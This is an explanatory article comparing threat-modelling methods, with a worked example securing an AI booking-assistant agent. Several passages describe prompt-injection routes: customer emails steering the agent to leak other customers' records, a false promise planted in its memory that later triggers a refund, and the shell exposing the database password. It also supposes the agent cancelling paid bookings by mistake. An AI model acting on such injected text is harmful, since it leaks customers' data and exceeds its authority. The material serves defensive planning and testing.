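| Architecture | What could go wrong with each part and flow? | Data flow diagram | Strangers' text joins the developer's instructions; the model's output runs as a command; a command prints the database password | Paid bookings cancelled by mistake; leaks through image links, if Telegram appears only as an input |
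| Assets | What is worth protecting? | List of assets and what each depends on | A customer's email leads to the database; the agent's messages deceive customers | Refunds the agent promises without authority; anything else not on the list |
| Attacker | Who would attack, and what can they reach? | Attacker profiles, a catalogue such as ATLAS, a diagram | A customer steals other customers' records, by eight possible paths | Accidents; a dishonest maintainer of the email plugin |
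| Scenario | What happens if a customer sends this email? | A concrete story, a list of entry points | A false promise enters the agent's memory and later produces a refund | Dull failures, such as missing logs; any story nobody thinks of |
| Risk | Which losses would hurt the business most? | Business aims, ratings of impact and likelihood | Stolen records, a booking site out of action, paid bookings cancelled by mistake | The false promise, if the team has set memory aside as a minor risk; harm that costs the business nothing |

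Most of the approaches find the theft of records by email, but only the scenario approach found the false promise. The other four might also be able to find it. For example, a developer drawing the agent's memory on a diagram might ask who can write to it and arrive at the same threat. The rows also share much of their material, because Van hamme and colleagues use a diagram, an asset list, attacker profiles, attack trees and risk ratings in a single method.

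MITRE's analysis of OpenClaw, which used ATLAS, started from known attacks and looked for techniques that several of them share. Van hamme and colleagues started from nine harmful outcomes for one business, including stolen API keys, weakened security settings and customers tricked into giving away their passwords. The two analyses produced different kinds of results. Some of the difference comes from the method, since a collection of attacks will not contain an accident. But the analyses were also done by different people, and Van hamme and colleagues assumed a particular deployment, with an email plugin and no sandbox, so two analyses are not enough to separate these causes. Van hamme and colleagues also accept that an attack tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues used, and they leave out privacy-specific threats.

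Researchers have to give several teams the same system to separate a method's effect from that of the people using it. A few have done so, mostly with students.

### How much does a STRIDE team find?

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, measured the results of 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams used STRIDE per element on an online newspaper system that had no security controls yet. The researchers used two measures:

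- Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct.
- Recall is the share of existing threats that the team reported.

Average precision was 0.81 and average recall 0.36. A typical team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

Results varied widely between teams around these averages. One team found 53 of 55 threats, and another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more hours or drew larger diagrams did not tend to find more correct threats. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more, perhaps because they better understood what the task involved. Most students did not find STRIDE difficult, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed. They overlooked denial-of-service threats most often and made the most mistakes with repudiation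 threats.

In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31, so the pattern held, though four teams are too few for firm conclusions. The study also had no comparison group, so it shows that beginners using STRIDE miss most threats, but not whether they would miss fewer with another method.

### Elements or interactions?

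*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) tested STRIDE per element against STRIDE per interaction. The experiment randomly divided 110 master's students into 27 teams, and each team used one variant to analyse a home monitoring system with sensors, a gateway and a cloud service. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students, who worked mostly in pairs and had about two hours for the analysis, compared with about four for the original teams. The table gives averages per team.

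| | 2018, element | 2018, interaction | 2022, element | 2022, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.49 | Not measured | Not measured |

Among these overall measures, only the difference in recall was statistically significant. These beginners got more complete results with STRIDE per element, possibly because its documentation is simpler. According to Shostack's textbook, however, the two variants lead to the same number of threats.

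The replication neither confirms nor refutes this, because Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall. The per-interaction teams were slightly more precise and slightly faster this time, but the differences were not significant. Mbaka and Tuma also could not show that the variants were equivalent, which they defined as differing by no more than 5 percentage points in precision and half a correct threat per hour. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the variants differ meaningfully in precision or speed. Mbaka and Tuma go too far in suggesting that their result negates the view that STRIDE per interaction suits experts better, because their participants were students and the difference could be due to chance.

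Individual teams also strongly influenced the averages. In the replication, one team in each group reported no correct threats, and one per-element team reported 63 incorrect ones. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as incorrect if it lacked a description or an assumption, even if the team had named the right component and category.

Repeating an experiment has changed the result in this field before. Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment by Labunets and colleagues in which students identified more threats with a visual method of risk assessment than with a textual one. When researchers repeated the experiment, the two methods produced threats of equivalent quality.

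### Cards, personas and attack trees

The two STRIDE variants start from a diagram. The Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre funded by the Department of Defense, compared three methods with less in common. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) reports on the study, in which more than 250 participants, from novices to professionals, used the methods.

- STRIDE, in a light version borrowed from the Ford Motor Company, starts from the architecture.
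- Security Cards is a deck of cards for brainstorming about the human impact of an attack and the attacker's motives, resources and methods.
- Persona non grata starts from a detailed fictional attacker. One example is "Mike", whom a town has turned down for a job. He steals radio equipment from his former employer and uses it to make the town's pumping stations release sewage.

Each team learned one method and applied it to either a drone or an aircraft maintenance app, then used another method on the other system. The researchers compared the results with a list of threats that professionals had identified.

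| Method | Teams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Great variation between teams |
| Security Cards | 23 | Most types of threat found, but substantial variation between teams |
| Persona non grata | 17 | Narrowest focus, most consistent results |

With some methods, no team found certain types of threat. This is the best evidence from these experiments that the starting point affects what people find, and it suggests a trade-off between breadth and consistency. A manager who can run only one session might prefer the persona non grata method, because its results depend less on who attends. But none of the three methods led teams to report most of the valid threats.

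Some methods also produced many items that were not on the professionals' list. Mead notes that these may be mistakes or just unusual. A Software Engineering Institute review of twelve methods counts the extra items from Security Cards as false positives. Whether they are mistakes matters, because a brainstorming method should produce unusual but real threats.

Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases in an experiment with 63 students, which comes close to testing the attacker-centric approach against the scenario-centric one. According to Scandariato and colleagues' summary, attack trees seemed to help students identify more threats, but Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the threats were correct. The students who used attack trees may therefore have listed more threats without finding more correct ones.

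### Starting from risk at two companies

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, tested two methods with professionals in the vehicle industry. Company A makes trucks and buses, and its staff analyse threats routinely. Company B develops and tests self-driving technology, and its participants were new to threat modelling. At each company, one team used STRIDE per element and ranked the threats at the end. The other used eSTRIDE, a variant that considers risk first.

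An eSTRIDE team first rates the importance of each asset's confidentiality, integrity and availability. It then follows the important assets through the system from source to destination and skips any type of threat that would not affect a high-priority property. For example, Company A's system delivers software updates to trucks. If the integrity of the update is the only high priority, the team can ignore information disclosure and denial of service.

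| | A, STRIDE | A, eSTRIDE | A, found by both | B, STRIDE | B, eSTRIDE | B, found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 6 | 40 | 32 | 14 |
| High priority | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Medium or low priority | 8 | 5 | 2 | 34 | 17 | 10 |
| Total time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | | 7 h | 5 h 45 min | |

The STRIDE and eSTRIDE teams found correct threats at similar rates, but the eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats. At company A, these included all four that the STRIDE team found. At company B, the STRIDE team found two high-priority threats that the eSTRIDE team missed. The eSTRIDE team at company A did not find its high-priority threats any sooner by considering risk first, because it spent most of the first day preparing the diagram and the ratings.

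The two teams at each company found largely different threats. At company A they found 19 different threats between them, and each team found about two thirds of these. At company B they found 58, of which the STRIDE team found 69% and the eSTRIDE team 55%. With only one session, each company would have missed many threats that its own staff could find.

It is less clear that the methods caused the difference. Each company had only one team per method, and the student experiments suggest that two teams using STRIDE might also have produced quite different lists. Unlike STRIDE, eSTRIDE begins with assets, follows whole paths and drops low-priority categories, so the study cannot show which of these changes helped. The extra high-priority threats are also partly to be expected, because eSTRIDE users are instructed to look for them.

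The priorities also depended on judgement. The researchers rated each threat themselves and checked the less clear cases with the companies. The STRIDE team at company A gave 73% of its threats the same priority as the researchers did, but the less experienced team at company B agreed with them on only 32%. An inexperienced team that uses eSTRIDE could therefore rate an asset too low at the start and never examine the threats to it.

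### Do these results apply to AI systems?

None of these experiments involved a language model or an agent. The closest was company B's system, which runs automated tests on components for self-driving vehicles, but the teams analysed the test platform itself. The user experiment with ThreatFinderAI concerned threats to AI but did not compare methods.

Some of the findings probably apply to AI systems too. Teams given the same system and method produced very different results, missed many threats and often did not notice. There is no reason to expect better results when the diagram includes a language model. The booking assistant's solo developer may be worse off than the students, who had teammates.

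The exact figures and the ranking of methods are less likely to carry over. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in Microsoft's published trees of example threats, which predate prompt injection, so a student who described prompt injection might have lost marks. The advantage of STRIDE per element could also disappear on an agent, because its checklist skips tampering if the team draws the model as an external entity. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the booking assistant's published description.

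### Language models as threat modellers

A solo developer might ask a language model to do the analysis, and IriusRisk, ThreatCanvas and STRIDEgpt offer this kind of help. Tests in 2025 compared their output with existing hand-made threat models of a web application, a message queue and a system of connected devices. The results were broadly comparable, but the tools found only some of the threats in the hand-made models. Some of the tools invented assets that the systems did not have.

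An invented asset wastes the reader's time and can also make a real risk look smaller than it is. Suppose a tool assumes that the booking assistant has an approval step, because many agents do. It might then rate the risk of a dangerous command as low, and a developer who skims the report might not notice the mistake. Checking every listed component against the real system catches this kind of error but does not reveal threats the tool left out.

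The term "AI-driven" also covers very different products. Many such tools use fixed rules to find threats and score risks, and use AI mainly to diagram the system, so a good result from one of them is weak evidence of how well a language model can find threats.

Wäspi's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Zurich, *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*, focuses on threats to AI systems. It extends ThreatFinderAI with a language model that receives only a data flow diagram and retrieves relevant entries from a collection of known threats. The prototype identifies and validates threats in separate steps, so that a weakness in one does not obscure the quality of the other. Wäspi tried several language models and retrieval settings, had people assess the results in interviews, and concluded that the approach can be valuable.

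Interviews are a reasonable way to check whether a list is useful and its entries make sense. They are weaker at revealing omissions, because interviewees see only the listed threats and have to think of the missing ones themselves. Working from a diagram alone suits early design, when little else exists, but it can miss threats such as the false promise to the booking assistant, which depends on refund rules that the diagram doesn't show.

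Both sets of tests date from the first half of 2025, and language models have improved enough since then that the error rates are probably out of date. A better model would still lack the refund rules unless somebody provided them, but it might prompt the user for them, which neither a checklist nor a fixed set of rules would do.

### Why "better" is hard to measure

To calculate recall, researchers need a complete list of the true threats to a system. Nobody has one, so they use a substitute. Scandariato and colleagues used Microsoft's threat trees, and the Software Engineering Institute used a list from professionals. Tuma and Scandariato drew up a separate list for each team from that team's own diagram. A team that forgot to draw a component might therefore not have lost any marks for missing the threats to it.

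The overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough idea of how many threats both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. If two teams find *a* and *b* threats, with *c* in common, the same method gives an estimated total of *a* × *b* / *c*. For company A this is 12 × 13 / 6 = 26 threats, 7 more than the two teams found together. For company B it is 40 × 32 / 14, or about 91, which leaves about 33 undiscovered.

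The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every threat is equally easy to find, but neither assumption holds. Both teams tend to find the obvious threats, which pushes the estimate down, while their different methods lead them to look in different places, which pushes it up. The numbers are therefore useful only as a reminder that even the combined list is probably incomplete.

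The result also depends on what counts as one threat. In the newspaper study, a list that repeated each threat for every element it could affect would have had 214 entries on average. The students could group similar elements, and Scandariato and colleagues scored them against a shorter list of about 60. The average team found 21 correct threats, which is about a third of the short list but a tenth of the long one.

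Counting correct threats also gives trivial ones as much credit as serious ones. Suppose one team lists ten ways to forge the sender of a support email, and another describes how a single email could expose the whole customer database. The first team would score ten and the second only one. Duplicates can inflate the count further. About 30% of the threats reported to Tuma and Scandariato were duplicates, which they excluded from the scores. Weighting threats by priority helps, but then the result depends on who assigns the priorities.

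Precision has a different weakness, because it can depend on how well a team records its threats. At company A, the STRIDE team's precision was 0.4, while the eSTRIDE team's was 1. Of the STRIDE team's 15 "incorrect" threats, 13 lacked enough information for Tuma and colleagues to assess them.

Researchers could instead look at what a team changes because of the analysis. Scandariato and colleagues did this informally in the third year of their study, when students wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Before, all four teams assumed that users would log in but did not specify how. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and a way for customers to check that they had reached the real site. However, some of the new requirements were too low-level, and the students might have improved just by spending longer on the system.

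For the developer of the booking assistant, this kind of evidence is more useful than a count of threats. A short threat model that leads the developer to use a restricted database account for support emails protects customers better than a list of fifty threats that leads to no changes. But the quality of a threat model is hard to judge afterwards. A successful attack may reveal a threat that the developer missed, whereas a year without incidents may only mean that nobody attacked the assistant.

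## How does a workshop combine the approaches?

Few teams use only one approach. In the community survey behind IriusRisk's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report*, 88% of respondents used STRIDE, and most companies combined it with elements of at least three other methods. The survey had only 73 complete responses. A commenter on the forum post *The First-Ever State of Threat Modeling Report is Here* suspected selection bias, because the organisers seemed to have recruited mostly from their own community.

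Teams usually combine the approaches in a workshop, where people who know different parts of a system work through it with a facilitator. A full assessment also includes preparation before the workshop and checks after it.

### Scoping and documents

Schneider's workshop service, *Agile Threat Modeling*, begins with a scoping meeting to choose between a top-down and a bottom-up workshop. A top-down workshop starts from attack scenarios. Schneider recommends it for teams that are new to threat modelling, know few details of the architecture, or want to deal with the most likely attacks first. A bottom-up workshop starts from the data flows and suits experienced teams that want a detailed view and can describe the architecture in advance.

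NCC Group's *Threat Modelling / Architecture Security Review* offers asset-based, software-based and attacker-based analysis in one engagement, for £750 to £3,000 per person per day. The consultants identify the assets, the main threats to them, the most likely methods of attack and the best protection. They also select threats for later penetration tests, in which testers attack the system with the owner's permission.

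The UK government's Secure by Design guidance places the workshop after a threat assessment and before a risk assessment (Government Security Group, *Performing threat modelling*, last updated October 2025). The threat assessment covers the attackers' motives, intentions and capabilities, so the team arrives at the workshop with its attacker profiles already written.

The facilitator also needs documents. Van hamme and colleagues collect architecture documentation, source code, deployment configurations and any existing security documents. For an agent, it helps to add the system prompt, the list of tools and their permissions, the model version and a few days of logs.

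These documents are often out of date. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations, who said that up-to-date architectural documentation was seldom available. Participants then start the session by correcting the diagram, which one interviewee considered "a bit of a waste of time". Some security teams draw a first version themselves from what the developers tell them. For the booking assistant, the facilitator should read the sandbox setting from OpenClaw's configuration instead of relying on the developer's memory.

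### Who takes part

Government Security Group treats threat modelling as a job for security specialists, with input from the team that delivers the service. In the Dutch organisations, developers, a product owner and an architect usually do the analysis, and someone from the security team facilitates. Verreydt and colleagues contrast this with *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021), an interview study with eleven experts, in which security teams worked separately and involved developers only to get information from them. Developers then miss the chance to learn about security, which the Dutch interviewees counted among the main benefits of threat modelling.

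An AI system needs a wider group than either arrangement provides.

| Participant | What they are likely to know |
|---|---|
| Product owner | Which losses the business could not survive, and which features it could drop |
| Engineers | How the system works now, including what nobody has documented |
| Data or model specialist | How the model behaves, and what may change with a new version |
| Security specialist | Attacks, controls and how controls fail |
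| Operations or incident response | What goes wrong in daily use, and what the logs would show |
| Legal or privacy adviser, for part of the day | Duties towards people whose data the system holds, and promises the agent could make |

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends including both machine-learning and cybersecurity practitioners. In the Dutch organisations, operations and incident-response staff rarely attended because they had no time. Two interviewees thought incident responders would be particularly useful because they know which weaknesses attackers really exploit.

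There is some evidence that people's jobs affect what they consider important. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues asked staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems, to name the asset that the rest of their work depended on. Sixteen of 18 technicians named a digital security tool, such as a firewall or a server. Four of six people in supporting roles named something less tangible, such as relationships, funding or policies. A workshop attended only by technicians would probably have produced a narrower list.

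### Why business impact usually comes first

A team commonly starts with business impact and assets, then draws the diagram, identifies attackers and scenarios, and finally ranks the risks. Each session reduces the work of the next. Once the booking assistant's developer says that leaked customer records would be disastrous, the team knows to draw every route to the database in detail. The finished diagram shows who can reach those routes, which limits the list of attackers. The team combines these attackers and routes into scenarios, which it can rank because it already knows how harmful each loss would be.

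Van hamme and colleagues draw the diagram before they ask about impact, because they use it to find the assets. The order matters little as long as the agenda leaves time to return to earlier steps, since a diagram nearly always reveals an asset that nobody had listed.

Van hamme and colleagues' impact session is easy to copy. The owner rates the damage for each combination of asset and security property. A "high" rating means major disruption or loss, with recovery that is slow or may be impossible. For the booking assistant, seven assets and three properties make 21 questions, but the researchers judged only 12 relevant. Those 12 take an hour at five minutes each.

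Three situations call for a different order.

- **An early design.** There may be no architecture to draw, so the team can start with losses and scenarios and sketch the diagram as it goes. The Dutch interviewees warned that a session held too early may lack a clear scope.
- **A live system.** The team should start from what is actually running, along with past incidents, because redesign is now expensive. James gives the example of spending a million pounds on new architecture to prevent an unlikely loss of £50,000. Cheaper controls and better detection may be all that the business can justify.
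- **A model bought through an API.** The team can shorten the discussion of training data and spend the time on suppliers, on the text that enters the prompt and on what the agent may do.

A team that buys its model needs to put suppliers and permissions on the workshop agenda deliberately, because AI-specific methods can miss both. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods, including ThreatFinderAI and *ADMIn*, to a small firm's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The firm used language models from Microsoft's Azure service. Nine of the ten risks on OWASP's list for language-model applications were relevant, but no method covered more than four. All three missed supply-chain weaknesses and excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom to act than it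 needs.

The comparison covers one system, and the researchers had to use their judgement to match each method's threats to OWASP's categories. Still, both gaps would matter for the booking assistant, which depends on a community plugin and can run any command. A facilitator can cover them by asking, for every part of the diagram, which supplier could change it and what the agent can do there that its task does not require.

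### The Software Engineering Institute's hybrid

A workshop can also combine methods that have the same starting point. *threat modeling 12 available methods*, a repost of the Software Engineering Institute's text, describes a hybrid method that the institute developed in 2018. It combines Security Cards and persona non grata with SQUARE, the institute's process for working out security requirements.

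Nine of the deck's 42 cards are about the human impact of an attack, and the other 33 are about the attacker. In the institute's earlier comparison, the cards gave broader results than the personas, so it makes sense to use the cards to widen the search and then keep the threats that a believable attacker could carry out.

The institute aimed for a method with no false positives, but its trial of the hybrid "gave inconclusive results", according to a later review by the Software Engineering Institute. The combination is plausible, but that trial doesn't show that it works better than the approaches it combines. Filtering threats by attacker would also remove accidents, because they have no attacker.

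### A one-day agenda for the booking assistant

The example agenda below does not come from a published workshop. It assumes that the solo developer, who is also the product owner and handles operations, has found a facilitator with security experience and a colleague who has built software with language models. A privacy adviser joins from 9:30 to 10:30.

| Time | Session | Approach | What it passes on |
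|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:30 | Scope | | A boundary: the agent, the email plugin, Telegram, the workstation and the database |
| 9:30–10:30 | Losses and assets | Risk, assets | The worst losses: leaked records, corrupted bookings, wrongful refunds |
| 10:45–12:00 | Diagram | Architecture | Marks where outsiders' text enters and where data can leave |
| 13:00–13:30 | Attackers and accidents | Attacker | A dishonest customer, a dishonest plugin maintainer, the agent's own mistakes |
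| 13:30–14:45 | Scenarios | Scenario | Six to eight short stories, with attack trees for the worst |
| 15:00–15:45 | Ranking | Risk | The five risks to deal with first |
| 15:45–16:30 | Controls | | A ticket for each risk, with an owner, a date and a test |
| 16:30–17:00 | Gaps and next review | All five | Threats set aside for later, and events that should reopen the model |

This is six and a half hours of work, which is a lot for one day. The Government Security Group recommends separate workshops for different groups of components. Schneider splits the work over two sessions and drafts about 70% of the threat model between the sessions, so that the team has a draft to correct and extend. The risk is that people stop looking for threats the draft has missed. The booking assistant's developer could stop at lunch, check the diagram against the real configuration, and do the rest another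 day.

### One threat from first mention to test

The theft of customer records by email would pass through the day as follows.

In the morning, the developer says that business customers would leave if competitors could see their bookings. The privacy adviser adds that the business would have legal duties after a leak. The group rates the impact as high (3).

During the diagram session, the model specialist points out that a customer's email and the results of a database query end up in the same prompt. The group marks the email as text from outsiders and the database as private data. It also marks four ways data could leave: email, the shell, images in Telegram, and links in Telegram.

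After lunch, the group adds a dishonest, low-skilled customer who can write to the agent and read its replies. In the scenario session, the group turns this into a story and then an attack tree. Every path in the tree includes the step where the agent reads other customers' records. With the default configuration, MATRA's tables give a risk of 9, the highest possible.

In the controls session, the developer suggests a database account that returns only the sender's own records. The facilitator asks two what-if questions.

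Switching the agent to a restricted account would achieve little on its own, because the agent can use the shell to read the main database password from the settings file in its workspace. The group decides on a separate support agent that has a small lookup tool but no shell, file, browser or Telegram access.

A customer could forge the sender's address, so the group decides that the lookup tool will work only for messages sent through a form on the booking site after login. Ordinary code, which the model cannot influence, then determines whose records the tool returns.

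| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Threat | A customer's message makes the agent reveal other customers' records |
| Risk | 9 now, 3 expected with the control |
| Control | A separate support agent whose lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's records |
| Owner and date | The developer, within two weeks; the email plugin stays off until then |
| Test 1 | Log in as invented customer A and ask the lookup tool for customer B's booking |
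| Test 2 | Try to open the settings file with the support agent's tools |
| Test 3 | Send hostile messages to a copy of the system and search everything it sends out for B's details |
| Reopen if | The support agent gets another tool, or the lookup tool gets access to another table |

The expected risk is 3 because a customer with low skill would now have to break the access checks in the lookup tool or the database. The first two tests don't involve the model's judgement, so they should give the same result every time. The third depends on the model and needs many attempts, but it could reveal a route the group overlooked. In a one-person business the owner is obvious, so the date and the tests are the useful parts of the record.

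### What happens after real sessions

The New York study is unusual because Stevens and colleagues followed the results for 120 days. They trained 25 staff, 37% of the organisation, in a method called Center of Gravity. None of the staff had used a threat-modelling method at work before. In this method, the analyst finds the asset that everything else depends on, works out what could disable it and who could take advantage, and writes a plan.

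After a one-hour class, each person spent an average of 37 minutes analysing their own job in an individual session. They proposed 147 measures, of which they considered 33% new, 31% improvements to existing defences and 36% already in place. The 64% described as "new and unimplemented" in the paper's introduction includes these improvements. Two of the organisation's leaders judged 16 of the 25 plans detailed enough to carry out immediately. One plan they judged not detailed enough listed "Better change control. Better roll back procedures."

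The organisation began to carry out some of the plans within a week. Over 120 days, the new defences blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. Staff also fixed three vulnerabilities in public web servers.

These results show that the analysis led to changes and that the changes blocked real attacks. But the study had no comparison group, so an hour of any structured thinking about security might have worked as well. The count of blocked attempts also doesn't show how many would have caused harm. The participants worked one at a time with an interviewer, so the study provides little evidence about group discussion.

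Verreydt and colleagues found less orderly practice in the Netherlands. Introductions to the method ranged from two or three slides to 45 minutes. Sessions usually ended when nobody had new threats to add or the group had covered every element. What happened next depended mostly on the team and the product owner's priorities, and few teams revisited their models. One organisation's threat modelling during procurement later prevented a ransomware attack, but participants found the general benefit hard to demonstrate, and one called it "an article of faith". Most interviewees advocated threat modelling, so they had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

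### Dominant voices, endless lists and forgotten findings

The Dutch interviewees said that teams lose interest when one or two people dominate a session or when it becomes too technical. Security Cards, which are meant to add creativity and move away from checklists (ACM Princeton Chapter, 2021), may help. A facilitator can deal one card to each person and allow two minutes of silent writing before anyone speaks, so that a customer-support employee, for example, gets a turn before a senior engineer has settled the matter. The evidence for the cards concerns the threats teams find with them, so their effect on who speaks is only a reasonable guess.

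Training examples can narrow a discussion too. One Dutch interviewee complained that teams repeat the threats from the example they have just seen. Stevens and colleagues avoided this by teaching with the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and an invented online shop, neither of which suggested answers for New York.

Lists grow quickly even for small systems. The email-processing system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. STRIDE per element would produce 6 × 10 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 27 + 2 × 2 = 166 questions. At two minutes each, that is five and a half hours before anyone has discussed a control. (The researchers limited their own analysis to the parts that used AI.)

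A time limit for each scenario keeps the list manageable, but it also cuts short the discussion of threats that take longer to understand. The group can put unfinished ones on a separate list and review it at the end of the day. For the booking assistant, the group might set aside a note about the agent's memory, then find that it matters once someone has mentioned refunds.

The most common failure comes after the workshop. *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI* (Yun, 2026) describes how a manager may put a finding on the backlog because the team is busy with a release. In IriusRisk's survey, 52% of respondents had no regular reporting to management and only 25% had a dashboard for their threat models. Without reports or a dashboard, a finding can stay on the backlog even though nobody has decided to accept the risk.

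The seven developers whom Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed asked for templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a connection to the tickets they already use. They had read a report on the three methods but had not applied them, so these are first impressions. Schneider's reports group findings under business, architecture, development and operations, according to who has to act on them. Automatic tickets are less helpful if a tool creates too many, and one Dutch interviewee dreaded getting ten thousand.

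Accepted risks also need follow-up. James finds that businesses often record a risk as accepted without telling the people who monitor the system. If the booking assistant's developer accepts the risk of an occasional slow query, an alert should still go off when the booking site stops responding.

Once the controls are in place, Government Security Group advises the team to compare them with the original threats and to get comments from security professionals who did not attend the workshop. A solo developer could swap reviews with another small business. Penetration testers can also use the threat model, and in the Dutch organisations their tests tended to turn up the same problems that teams had left unresolved. Some interviewees wanted testers to say when a control had worked, because teams that receive an almost empty report may conclude that they wasted their time.

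### What should reopen the threat model

Government Security Group recommends repeating the exercise when a design change affects security or when new threats appear. An agent can change in ways that its owner may not think of as design changes, so it helps to list in advance the events that call for a repeat. The team seldom has to repeat the whole day.

| Event | Example | Where to start again |
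|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The support agent may now issue refunds | Losses, then scenarios |
| New data source | The agent starts to read customers' reviews | Diagram |
| Changed model | The developer moves to a new version of Claude | Tests, then likelihood ratings |
| Changed supplier | Someone else takes over the email plugin | Attackers |
| Incident or near miss | The agent almost cancels paid bookings | The scenario that should have predicted it |

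A changed model is easy to overlook because every box and arrow on the diagram may still be correct. A developer who has kept the hostile test messages from the workshop can quickly run them again.

### Can a workshop keep up with an agent?

Critics argue that occasional workshops cannot keep pace with AI systems. *AI Security Priorities* warns that today's threat models may become obsolete as the systems advance. The booking assistant's developer could install a plugin in minutes and not think about the threat model until the following year. Even for ordinary software, fewer than half of the organisations surveyed in *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025), by the vendor Security Compass, formally model threats on every release.

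Advocates of continuous threat modelling reply that the model should be a file that changes with the system. Schneider's free tool Threagile keeps the components, data flows and their properties in a text file, from which a team can regenerate the diagrams and the risk report after each change. James describes also checking the model automatically. If a developer's infrastructure change breaks a trust boundary, the build fails before the change reaches customers.

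For the booking assistant, the file could state the workshop's conclusion about support messages:

```
agent: support
  may read:   the customer's message, that customer's bookings
  may use:    lookup, reply
  never:      shell, files, browser, Telegram
```

A short program could compare this with the agent's actual configuration every night and turn the agent off if they differ. That would catch a plugin or permission that somebody added in a hurry, which is a common way to lose a good control.

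None of the Dutch organisations had connected threat modelling to the automated pipeline that builds and releases their software, mostly because they lacked suitable tools, and one interviewee could not see how it would work. Existing tools also represent business rules poorly, so an automatic check would probably miss the false promise about refunds.

Automatic configuration checks also miss changes that happen outside the configuration. The agent's memory fills with new notes every day, and a community plugin may send its data somewhere new after an update. So the developer needs to run the hostile test messages on a schedule as well as after known changes, and to read a sample of the agent's memory from time to time.
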